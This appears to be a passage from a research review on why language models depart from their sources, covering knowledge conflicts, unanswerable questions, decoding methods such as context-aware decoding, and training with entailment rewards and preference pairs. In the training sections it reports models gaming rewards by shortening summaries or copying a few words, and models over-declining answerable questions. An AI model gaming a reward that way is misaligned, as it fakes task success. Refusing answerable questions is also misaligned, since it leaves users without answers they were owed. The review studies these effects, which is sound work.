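All 39 models did worse with the counterfactual source. Qwen3.6-27B declined to answer in only 13% of those cases, so about 40% of its responses were wrong answers. Some of these may not have come from memory, but the questions were the same, so the conflict with stored knowledge probably caused most of the drop.

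This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that models readily follow a coherent false passage. But Xie and colleagues let the models choose between the stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain", while the models in the newer test wrote their own answers. The two groups also produced their false passages differently. Whatever the explanation, how often a model follows a false source depends heavily on how that source is written. Models are probably least likely to follow a source when a single word is wrong in an otherwise familiar passage, such as one that names Bergen as the capital of Norway.

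### Habitual answers

A model's stored associations can override a source even when its answer contradicts no fact in that source. If a user says that a car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive there, many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking. But the user has to bring the car to have it washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built 500 two-choice questions of this kind, each with the deciding detail in the prompt. In one, payroll scans receipts, the toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The right answer is a copy, but one model chose the original.

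Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 3.6% of these questions incorrectly, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. All four have successors, which may do better.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two lines of inference, one common in the training data and one that fits the prompt. For a prompt $z$, a habitual answer $y_s$ and a correct answer $y^*$, they derive approximately

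$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid z, s)}{P(y^* \mid z, *)},$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ measure how common the two lines of inference were in pretraining. The last fraction compares how strongly each one leads to its own answer. If walking short distances is common enough in the training data, the habitual answer becomes the more probable one.

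The derivation assumes that once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative plausibility. This nearly assumes the conclusion, that the model ignores the deciding detail. Hu and colleagues say the assumption fits cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in training, and they also give a version in which the prompt has a limited influence. They could not inspect the models' training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

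Their other experiment shows how much a source can help. They gave a description that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. With only the two names to choose from, the models made errors on 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors despite having the relevant knowledge. In 61% of the cases it got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, correctly answered separate questions about both of the relevant facts.

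When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. Providing a written source evidently works very well when the source states the relevant facts and the model has no strong habit of answering differently.

All the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names can't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the competition comes from specific associations, such as the one between a person and an award. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models can count how often each association occurs in the training data.

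### When the source lacks the answer

If a user asks what started the fire in Bergen, a faithful model has to say that the news item doesn't give a cause. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to separate such cases from ones where the retrieved documents are sufficient to infer the answer. The paper then uses another prompt to classify each response as correct, abstaining or incorrect, and labels the incorrect ones "hallucinate".

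This helps identify whether retrieval or the model is at fault, but it uses "hallucinate" differently from research on summaries. If a model correctly remembers that an electrical fault caused the fire, its answer counts as correct even though the item doesn't support it, so a model can score well without keeping to its source.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues' benchmark counts such answers as errors. For each question, it has one source with the necessary information and a nearly identical one without it. To make the second version, the researchers replaced a key fact with an irrelevant one, or had a language model remove or blur the information. This design isolates the effect of the missing fact, because the question and most of the text stay the same. These are averages over the benchmark's four parts:

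| Model | Answers although the source is insufficient | Declines although the source is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning mode off | 28% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23% | 7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 17% | 18% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12% | 48% |

By these averages, 34 of the 39 models (the text of the study says 35) answered when they should have declined more often than they declined when they should have answered. Olmo-3-7B answered the fewest questions without support, but it also refused nearly half of those it could have answered. Even Gemma-4-31B got only 58% of the questions right with both sources, answering correctly from the sufficient one and declining with the insufficient one.

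Gemma-4-31B gave unsupported answers to 39% of questions that combined several facts, compared with 20% of those that needed a single fact. Suppose the question is where the director of a film grew up, and the source names the director but not the town. The model then has most of what it needs and can supply the town from memory.

In many cases, the models evidently filled gaps in the source from memory. Every model sometimes gave the right answer when the source was insufficient, and in most families the larger models did so more often. Larger models have stored more facts, so they can fill more gaps. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from the remaining text, but guessing alone would not explain why they became more common with model size.

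A model can also take an unsupported answer from the source itself. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) summarizes a 2022 experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the changes and still gave a likely name from the passage. Earlier summarizers made similar intrinsic errors when they used names from the article in the wrong role.

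The reason models answer instead of declining is less certain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that post-training is partly responsible because it often rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake, but their comparison of finished models can't confirm this.

A request to summarize something the source lacks can have the same problem as an unanswerable question. The Taiwanese nursing notes that included an average body temperature missing from the patient's record may be an example. If a form has a place for a temperature, most completed forms in the training data will have a number there.

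### What happened when researchers removed half the weights

If stored knowledge competes with the source, removing some of it might make a model more faithful. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, a study of *pruning*, which sets a model's least important weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. They removed half the weights from five decoder-only models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then had the original and pruned models summarize news articles, legal contracts and reports of medical trials.

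They scored the summaries with three automatic measures, two of them versions of SummaC. The pruned models had a lower risk of hallucination in nearly all of 300 comparisons, and 284 of the differences were statistically significant. Human judges also compared 100 pairs of news summaries for each of two models. For Llama-2 7B, they found more hallucinations in the original model's summary in 31 pairs and in the pruned model's in 14. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 12 and 10, which is no real difference.

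The pruned models were worse in other ways. With Llama-2 7B, the judges said the pruned model's summary left out more of the important information in 18 pairs, and the original model's summary did in 5. The pruned model's summary was more repetitive in 9 pairs, and the original's in none. A summary that leaves out more has fewer opportunities for error, which could account for part of the improvement.

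Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, forcing the model to rely more on the source. Their evidence is that summaries from models with half their weights removed generally shared more wording with the source. One error they report may fit this explanation. An article calls the boxer Amir Khan "Bolton-born", but a model's summary says he was born in Boston, a far more common name. A model with weaker associations might have copied "Bolton".

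But they didn't test whether the pruned models had lost the facts that the original models added. Pruning damages a model's command of language as well as its memory. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Llama-2 7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 10.8 in the pruned version that the human judges saw, and higher perplexity means worse predictions. A model that writes less well may copy more simply because copying is easier, and more copying would also raise SummaC scores.

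Copying can't be the whole explanation for the Llama-2 models. As the researchers removed up to 30% of the weights, the summaries shared less wording with the source text, but the measured risk of hallucination also fell slightly. Lost knowledge could be tested directly as a reason for this drop by asking the pruned models for the stored facts that the original models had added to their summaries. If the pruned models could still recall those facts but no longer added them, lost knowledge would not explain the drop.

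### Which causes have the best evidence

Flawed references remain the best-supported cause of departures from the input text in models that learned from them or received them as examples in a prompt. The main evidence is the GPT-3 experiment with XSum examples.

When a model is given only a source and a request, missing information is the best-supported explanation for why it departs from the source. Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed a key fact from the source, kept the question the same, and found that recent models from several families often gave unsupported answers. This result also fits the additions to XSum summaries, where the source articles often lacked facts that appeared in the reference summaries. The explanation is weaker on why a model fills the gap instead of leaving it.

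The next cause is stored knowledge that overrides a fact stated in the text. There is little doubt that this happens, because it appears in models from T5 to Qwen3.6 in experiments that change the source directly. Its importance in ordinary use is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from questions about facts that researchers had deliberately falsified. Most articles that people summarize agree with what the model has stored, so memory is more likely to add a detail than to contradict one. Hu and colleagues' account of habitual answers is plausible, but it relies on two-choice questions and on training frequencies that they couldn't observe. The pruning result is even weaker support, because lost memory is only one of several possible explanations for it.

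Of the proposed causes, the decoder-only design has the least evidence behind it. The predicted loss of attention is negligible for short summaries, the bound excludes almost nothing, and the measured difference comes from very small models. The design could matter only when a model writes a long output from a short source. A fair test would have people check such outputs from the paired models that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained.

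## 2023 to 2026: prompts and word-choice rules that give the source more weight

Users can make a trained model follow its source more closely by rewording the prompt, and developers can do so by changing the rule that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Neither method changes the model's weights. Most of this work targets knowledge conflicts.

### Telling the model to use only the source

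Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions with different wording. The plainest prompt had only a passage and a question. One variant added "based on the given text" to the question, and another began with an instruction such as "read the given information and answer the corresponding question". A third put "Bob said" before the quoted passage and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The idea was that people often answer factual questions from memory, but have to read Bob's words to find out what he thinks.

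One test used passages in which the answer had been replaced with a different one, and measured the memorization ratio, which is lower when a model follows the passage more often. A second test used about 50 questions whose retrieved documents lacked the answer, and offered "I don't know" as a choice.

| Prompt | Memorization ratio | Correct "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 30.6% |
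| "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 65.3% |
| Instruction | 17.7% | 81.6% |
| "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 83.3% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 87.8% |

In one altered passage, someone called Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the first three prompts and "Bosco" to the two that mentioned Bob.

Worked examples in the prompt could help or hurt. The last prompt's ratio fell to 3.0% with examples based on altered passages. The plain prompt's ratio rose from 35.2% to 53.3% with examples based on ordinary passages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ordinary examples show the model questions it could answer without reading the passage.

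A prompt can also make a model too cautious. With the last prompt and three examples, the much smaller Llama-2-7B correctly declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, but it answered only 44% of the answerable ones correctly, down from 89% with the plain prompt and no examples.

These gains are large partly because the plain prompt had no instruction to use the passage. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared the instruction "Answer the question using the passage" with a stricter one to follow the passage even when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Across six open models, the stricter instruction raised the average score on NQ-Swap, the set of questions with swapped answers, from 56.9 to 60.3 out of 100, and on counterfactual questions from FaithEval from 63.6 to 64.8. If a prompt already has an instruction to use the source, making that instruction firmer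 seems to add little.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed the choice of words instead. Their method, *context-aware decoding* (CAD), runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. Each run gives every word $w$ a *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. CAD combines the two logits:

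$$\text{score}(w) = (1+a)\,L_{\text{with}}(w) - a\,L_{\text{without}}(w)$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and $a=0$ is ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{with}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(w)}{p_{\text{without}}(w)}\right)^{a}.$$

A word therefore gains if the source makes it more likely, and loses if the source makes it less likely.

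Suppose the news item about the library fire calls Bergen the capital of Norway, and a user asks which city the item names as the capital. These are invented probabilities for the next word, with $a=1$ and all other words treated as one:

| Next word | With the source | Without it | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Oslo | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.36 | 0.18 |
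| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 |

Ordinary decoding favours Oslo. With CAD, Bergen wins easily, because the source made it four times as likely.

Shi and colleagues used $a=1$ for knowledge conflicts and $a=0.5$ for summaries. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised the model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. In their example, an XSum article reported the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. Ordinary decoding called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, while CAD gave only his surname, his best-known roles and the day of his death.

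The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model they tested. The 11-billion-parameter version went from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap. On the original questions, where the passage was accurate, it dropped from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### How the correction breaks correct answers

Lee and colleagues give an example of such a drop. Llama-3.1-8B was given a passage that lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and was asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*. It answered correctly with ordinary sampling, but with CAD it answered "Zooey Rice".

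The formula shows how this can happen. In another invented example, the model gives "Rashida" a probability of 0.6 both with and without the passage, because it already has the answer stored. The passage raises "Zooey" from 0.02 to 0.2. At $a=1$, "Rashida" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "Zooey" scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the wrong name wins. CAD favors words that would be surprising without the source, so a correct answer the model already had gets no boost.

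A smaller $a$ reduces the accuracy lost with CAD. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with mostly accurate passages. Accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary decoding and 40.2% with CAD at $a=1$. At $a=0.25$, the best setting they found, CAD reached 79.6%, still below ordinary decoding.

Over-correction can also pull in irrelevant material. Asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama-3-70B with context-aware decoding (CAD) described a police officer who had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds. The response was consistent with the source article, which mentions him, but did not answer the question.

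### Adjusting the strength

AdaCAD sets $a$ separately for each word, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the source. This divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. The correction is therefore weak when the source has little effect on the probabilities.

In the film example, the divergence is about 0.08. "Zooey" would become the top answer only if $a$ were above 0.48, so AdaCAD keeps the right answer. In the Bergen example, the divergence is about 0.09, but "Bergen" overtakes "Oslo" only when $a$ is above 0.13, so AdaCAD still answers "Oslo". The divergences are almost equal, although only the Bergen example needs a correction. A single measure of how much the source changes the probabilities therefore isn't always enough to distinguish such cases.

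COIECD, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, sorts cases into conflict and no conflict with an entropy-based threshold, and decodes differently in each. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, also took into account how much more certain the model becomes with the source, and how far its top word leads the second. These are results from the two papers for Llama-3-70B. The last two columns give AlignScore results:

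| Decoding | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 90.2% | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| CAD | 81.3% | 54.6% | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| COIECD | 57.3% | 88.6% | 85.5 | 73.8 |
| AdaCAD | 70.1% | 88.8% | 95.0 | 85.8 |
| CoCoA | 88.3% | 93.0% | 95.7 | 87.9 |

AdaCAD scores 11 points lower than CAD on NQ-Swap, but avoids CAD's large drop on TriviaQA. COIECD barely helps on NQ-Swap and makes the summaries worse.

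In this table, CAD no longer improves news summaries. One possible reason is that the baselines differ. Shi and colleagues picked words partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues always took the most probable word, which they found worked better on CNN/DailyMail. CAD makes unlikely words rarer, so in Shi and colleagues' tests it may have corrected some errors caused by random choice. The summary scores also call for caution, since Tamber and colleagues found AlignScore barely better than chance at classifying large models' news summaries.

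CoCoA has the best results in the table, but its published formula doesn't explain them. The formula is

$$q(w) \propto p_{\text{with}}(w)^{\lambda}\,p_{\text{without}}(w)^{1-\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This is a compromise between the two runs, so if both prefer Oslo to Bergen, no value of $\lambda$ can make Bergen win. It is hard to see how such a blend could add 33 points on NQ-Swap, where the problem is that models prefer the stored answer. The printed rule for $\lambda$ also lowers the source's weight as conflict rises, although Khandelwal and colleagues describe the opposite. Perhaps their code differs from the paper.

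Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, mostly stopped blending the two runs. If the runs roughly agree and the one without the source is confident, their method uses the word from the run without the source. Otherwise it uses the word from the run with the source, and it falls back on CoCoA for only 1% to 2% of words. The aim is to stop a distracting passage from spoiling an answer that was already right. In one test, a passage about US relations with China mentions an announcement in 1978, and the method keeps the model's stored answer, January 1, 1979.

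That answer is true, but the quoted passage doesn't support it, so by the standard of faithfulness the method has kept an extrinsic hallucination. It would also output "Oslo" in the Bergen example, because the divergence is low and confidence is high in the run without the source. On 100 NQ-Swap questions, it scored 51%, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding with the source.

Lee and colleagues changed what the source run is compared with. Removing the passage, as CAD does, also removes the instruction to use it. They made two separate comparisons, one with an unrelated passage and one with the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory. If $L_P$ and $L_I$ are the logits from these two runs, the score is

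$$L_{\text{with}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{with}} - L_P) + 1.0\,(L_{\text{with}} - L_I).$$

The second comparison gets more weight because it matters mostly when the passage contradicts the model's stored answer. If the passage and the stored answer agree, the model gives much the same answer under either instruction, so the difference is small.

Averaged over six models, CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on counterfactual passages but lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary ones. The new method raised scores on both, by 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It scored higher than CAD on NQ-Swap (64.9 against 62.4) but lower on FaithEval (70.0 against 73.7). It takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling because it needs three runs for every word.

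### Raising words that appear in the source

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct approach of adding a bonus to the logit of every word that occurs in the source. A bonus of 1 multiplies a word's odds against any word without a bonus by about 2.7. The simplest version gives every source word the same bonus. A second version scales the bonus by the divergence that AdaCAD uses, and a third gives larger bonuses to words that receive attention or resemble the rest of the source in meaning.

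These are results for Llama-3-8B, with FactKB scores for summaries and accuracy for NQ-Swap:

| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.6 | 45.8 | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 86.5% |
| COIECD | 83.5 | 51.9 | 6.3% |
| Boosting, same bonus | 95.2 | 66.3 | 34.9% |
| Boosting, scaled by divergence | 97.2 | 66.9 | 34.9% |
| Boosting, weighted by word | 94.3 | 55.3 | 32.4% |

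Boosting did best on summaries but far worse than AdaCAD on NQ-Swap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it suits tasks where the source needs reinforcing, and that suppressing stored knowledge works better when that knowledge directly contradicts the source. Three annotators rated outputs from CNN/DailyMail and NQ-Swap for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The word-weighted version averaged 4.31, AdaCAD 4.03 and CAD 3.82.

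The tables have no row for ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any method improved on it. The older methods' scores also differ from those in other papers. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, Wang and colleagues reported 78% for CAD, 62% for AdaCAD and 51% for COIECD. Zhang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model and random sampling, which evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

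Boosting also supports words, not claims. "Two firefighters hurt" consists entirely of words from the Bergen item, which says that nobody was hurt.

### Checking a sentence before it is finished

An entailment model can judge claims, but it normally needs complete sentences. *Lookahead decoding*, a 2023 method by Wan and colleagues, therefore finishes the summary provisionally for each candidate word, scores the results, picks the next word and repeats the process. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing all those provisional summaries takes a very long time, and that an error in the provisional ending lowers the score of a beginning that may be faithful.

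They trained a small entailment model to judge unfinished text. They counted a beginning as entailed if the source would entail at least one sensible completion of it. "A fire closed the main library in Bergen, the" passes because the sentence could still be completed faithfully. Adding "capital" would make it fail. For training, they took summaries with a marked error and labelled beginnings that stopped before the error as entailed and those that included it as not entailed.

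During writing, the model scores each likely next word. If the probability of entailment $p$ is below 0.5, the method changes that word's logit:

$$L \leftarrow L + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.1$, the word's odds fall to a ninth. Words with $p$ above 0.5 get no bonus, so the method leaves most of the model's choices unchanged.

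Harary and colleagues measured the share of summary sentences that a later, larger version of MiniCheck accepted as supported. These are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Decoding | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 71.7% | 1.7 |
| CAD | 70.1% | 75.5% | 13.3 |
| Lookahead | 70.9% | 75.9% | 114.1 |
| PrefixNLI | 74.8% | 79.2% | 4.8 |

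CAD should take roughly twice as long as ordinary decoding, not eight times as long, so a better implementation would probably narrow that gap. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PrefixNLI raised the share from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN/DailyMail.

Using a larger model can be simpler than adding PrefixNLI. With ordinary decoding, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 76.2% on XSum in 3.1 seconds, scoring higher and running faster than the smallest model did with PrefixNLI. PrefixNLI makes most sense when memory is limited or when the user is already running the largest model they can.

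The checker misses a lot. On beginnings taken from real model summaries, its F1 for unsupported text was 48%, compared with 33% for a MiniCheck model of similar size. In the first third of a sentence, its F1 was 27%. One entailment model guided the writing and another graded it, so errors that both overlook would not show up in the results. However, ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved.

All of these methods only shift probabilities, so the model can still choose an unsupported word. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) use a hard rule for quotations, intended for aircraft maintenance. Once the model writes an opening bracket, it can only copy a passage word for word from the source or close the bracket. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine but makes the text somewhat less fluent. The model can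 still use a genuine quotation in a false statement, such as that the Bergen library will stay shut for "[two hours]".

### Misread sources and hidden probabilities

If a model misreads its source, CAD can make the mistake more likely. In one chat, Boris says he'll tell Brian to bring in the laundry. Suppose that without the chat, each name has a probability of 0.001, and that with it, a model that misunderstands the chat gives the wrong name, "Boris", 0.6 and "Brian" 0.3. At $a=1$, CAD increases the ratio between them from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The source makes both names more likely, and the formula doesn't check which one is correct. A plausible inference, such as calling Johnny "their son", could gain in the same way, because the conversation suggests it.

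These methods help only a little when the answer is missing from the source. On such questions in FaithEval, Lee and colleagues' method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44% to 50%, even though the prompt asked for that reply. When the source is false, a method that works will make the model repeat the falsehood. Lee and colleagues advise anyone who retrieves passages from sources they don't control to check those passages before using them.

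Every method here except prompting needs the model's probabilities for each possible word, and some also need its attention weights. Companies that offer models only through an online service often withhold these, so their users can usually change only the prompt. For the same reason, the experiments used open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters. Tao and Agrawal found that distracting passages also turned correct answers from GPT-5.2 into wrong ones, but they couldn't try any of the decoding methods on it.

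## 2023 to 2026: training models to keep to a source and to cite it

Context-aware decoding and similar methods need a model's word probabilities whenever it generates text, and many users can't access them. Developers can instead train the model to follow its source, after which an ordinary prompt is enough. But they need training targets other than human-written references, because training on references like those in XSum teaches a model to add facts that aren't in the source.

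### Rewarding summaries that the source entails

Reinforcement learning can use an entailment score as the reward. The model writes an output, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summarizer by Li and colleagues that already used the entailment score of its summaries as a reward.

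Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried this at a larger scale in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They fine-tuned T5, an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, on XSum in the usual way, then repeated four steps that need no reference summaries. First, the summarizer writes a summary of an article. Second, an NLI model of the same size estimates the probability that the article entails the summary. Third, the program subtracts a penalty from this probability if the summarizer has become more likely to write that summary than it was before these steps began. Fourth, training makes the summary's words more likely if the resulting score is higher than a second network predicted, and less likely otherwise. The second network learns to predict these scores during training.

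For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward is

$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}) - \alpha \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of the summary before reinforcement learning and now. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here are three summaries of the Bergen news item with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 0.1$:

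| Summary | Probability of entailment | Change since the start | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen's main library expects to stay shut until March after a fire. | 0.97 | 10 times as likely | −0.26 |
| There was a fire. | 0.99 | 500,000 times as likely | −1.32 |
| A fire at Bergen's main library injured two people. | 0.03 | none | −3.16 |

With the penalty, the informative summary gets the highest reward, which would otherwise go to "There was a fire", but that empty summary still scores higher than the false one. A summarizer that can't reliably write detailed, faithful summaries therefore gets a higher reward by leaving things out.

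Human raters checked summaries of 100 XSum articles and judged the summary to be supported by the article in 27.3% of ratings before reinforcement learning and 56.6% after it. With a stronger penalty and less random word choice, the figure was 39.0%. Roit and colleagues also used the same NLI model to filter the training data, as earlier researchers had done with other checkers, and fine-tuned T5 on what was left. This raised the figure to only 31.3%, so the NLI model worked much better as a reward than as a filter.

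The summaries did get shorter, from 21.7 words to 17.7 on average. If every word carried the same risk of being unsupported, this cut alone would raise the share of supported summaries from 27% to about 35%. The real effect was probably larger, because the summarizer mostly dropped risky details. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the NLI verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summarizer had left out a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. In 13, it had used a broader description, such as astronauts who "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida. Readers don't seem to have minded, as they said the summary captured what was important in 78.0% of ratings, up from 61.6%.

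As the table suggests, the smallest version of T5, with 220 million parameters, failed by shortening its summaries, to about half the length of the references. Copying, the other feared shortcut, was less of a problem. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches still averaged only about one word.

A more serious limit is that the NLI model misses many errors. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries written after training, while human raters accepted 56.6%. Because it found so few errors to penalize, more training against it could have removed few of those that remained. Most of these errors were small additions of names, numbers, places and roles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a title the article never mentions. Roit and colleagues suspect that the NLI model accepted such additions because it had stored the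 same facts itself.

The reward also comes only at the end of a summary and doesn't show which words were at fault. Harary and colleagues suggest their checker for unfinished sentences could give a reward at each word, but they used it only to guide decoding.

### Preference training on faithful and stubborn answers

Preference training replaces the scorer with pairs of answers, one better than the other. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built such pairs from passages with altered facts. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The reasoning in the faithful answer follows the passage and arrives at Komšić, while the reasoning in the "stubborn" answer follows real facts and arrives at Charles III.

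They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a faithful answer $f$ and a stubborn answer $s$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f)}{p_{\text{old}}(f)} - \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the faithful answer gains on the stubborn one. It can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the stubborn answer loses more.

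After training, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer to 74% of new questions of the same kind, up from 24%, and Llama-2-7B rose from 62% to 92%. On questions that depended on several altered facts, Qwen2-7B rose from 10% to 55%. The best prompt, which combined the "Bob's opinion" wording with an instruction, brought Qwen2-7B to 58% on the simpler questions. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone left it at 25%. Both kinds of training used the same faithful answers, so the contrast with a stubborn answer evidently mattered.

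Bi and colleagues also checked whether their method harmed the models, using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplies no source. Scores rose for some models and fell for others, by about two points at most. They acknowledged they hadn't tested the method much on ordinary retrieval, where passages are usually accurate but often incomplete.

Later tests found a loss that TruthfulQA couldn't reveal. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, compared several training methods on Llama-3-8B. The XSum column gives the share of summaries in which MiniCheck found every statement supported, and the others give accuracy:

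| Training | Altered facts (Bi and colleagues' test) | FaithEval, multiple choice | Questions with retrieved passages | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.2% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning on short answers | 70.3% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| SCOPE, preference pairs from XSum | 64.6% | 55.7% | 46.2% | 70.3% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% |

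Context-DPO improved the model on the kind of question it was built for but hardly changed its summaries. On FaithEval, accuracy dropped by more than 14 points, even though those questions also have sources that contradict common knowledge. The multiple-choice format may be the reason, because fine-tuning on short answers also lowered accuracy. SCOPE, which trained on summaries, did best at summaries among the older methods. Preference training seems to teach a model to follow its source in one type of task, with little transfer to others.

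### Rewards that need no judge

CANOE, the method in the last row, is Si and colleagues' own. They took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, some mix in irrelevant material, and some contain a false fact. Because the right answer is known in advance, a program can check the model's answer by comparing strings, without relying on an entailment model.

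Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. When rewarded only for correct short answers, the model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. On tasks that called for full sentences, GPT-4o's rating of the model's writing fell from 64.3 to 23.5 out of 100. The copying also made the faithfulness score meaningless, so the researchers did not report one.

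The remedy was to ask for a long answer as well as a short one. The program scores the long answer by giving it to the model in place of the passage, and awards a point if the model can still answer the question correctly. For example, if the question is where Super Mario comes from, the long answer "Super Mario originated from Japan" would pass. With this change, the writing score rose to 79.7.

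However, the test only checks that the long answer contains the right fact, so the reward doesn't penalize extra details. "Super Mario originated from Japan, where he was first drawn on a napkin" would earn the same point. The improvement on XSum still suggests that training on the question carried over to the rest of the text.

An example that Si and colleagues present as a success shows a related weakness. When asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen-2.5-7B replied that the answer wasn't in the passages. The trained version found a sitcom episode in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", inferred that Greeks might say this too, and added that the word often expresses joy or excitement. The researchers marked the first answer wrong and the second right. If "supported" is read strictly, the first answer was better unless some passage connects the word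 with Greek custom.

Every CANOE training passage contains an answer, so the training includes no cases where the model should decline. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark pairs each question with a sufficient and an insufficient source, used GRPO to study this. More answerable training examples improved the model's answers but led it to answer more often without support. More unanswerable examples had the opposite effect, and the model began to decline questions that the source answered. Even with a mix of the two, if the answerable examples come from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, the model can learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking the source. Pairing the same questions with sources that do and don't contain the key fact would remove that clue.

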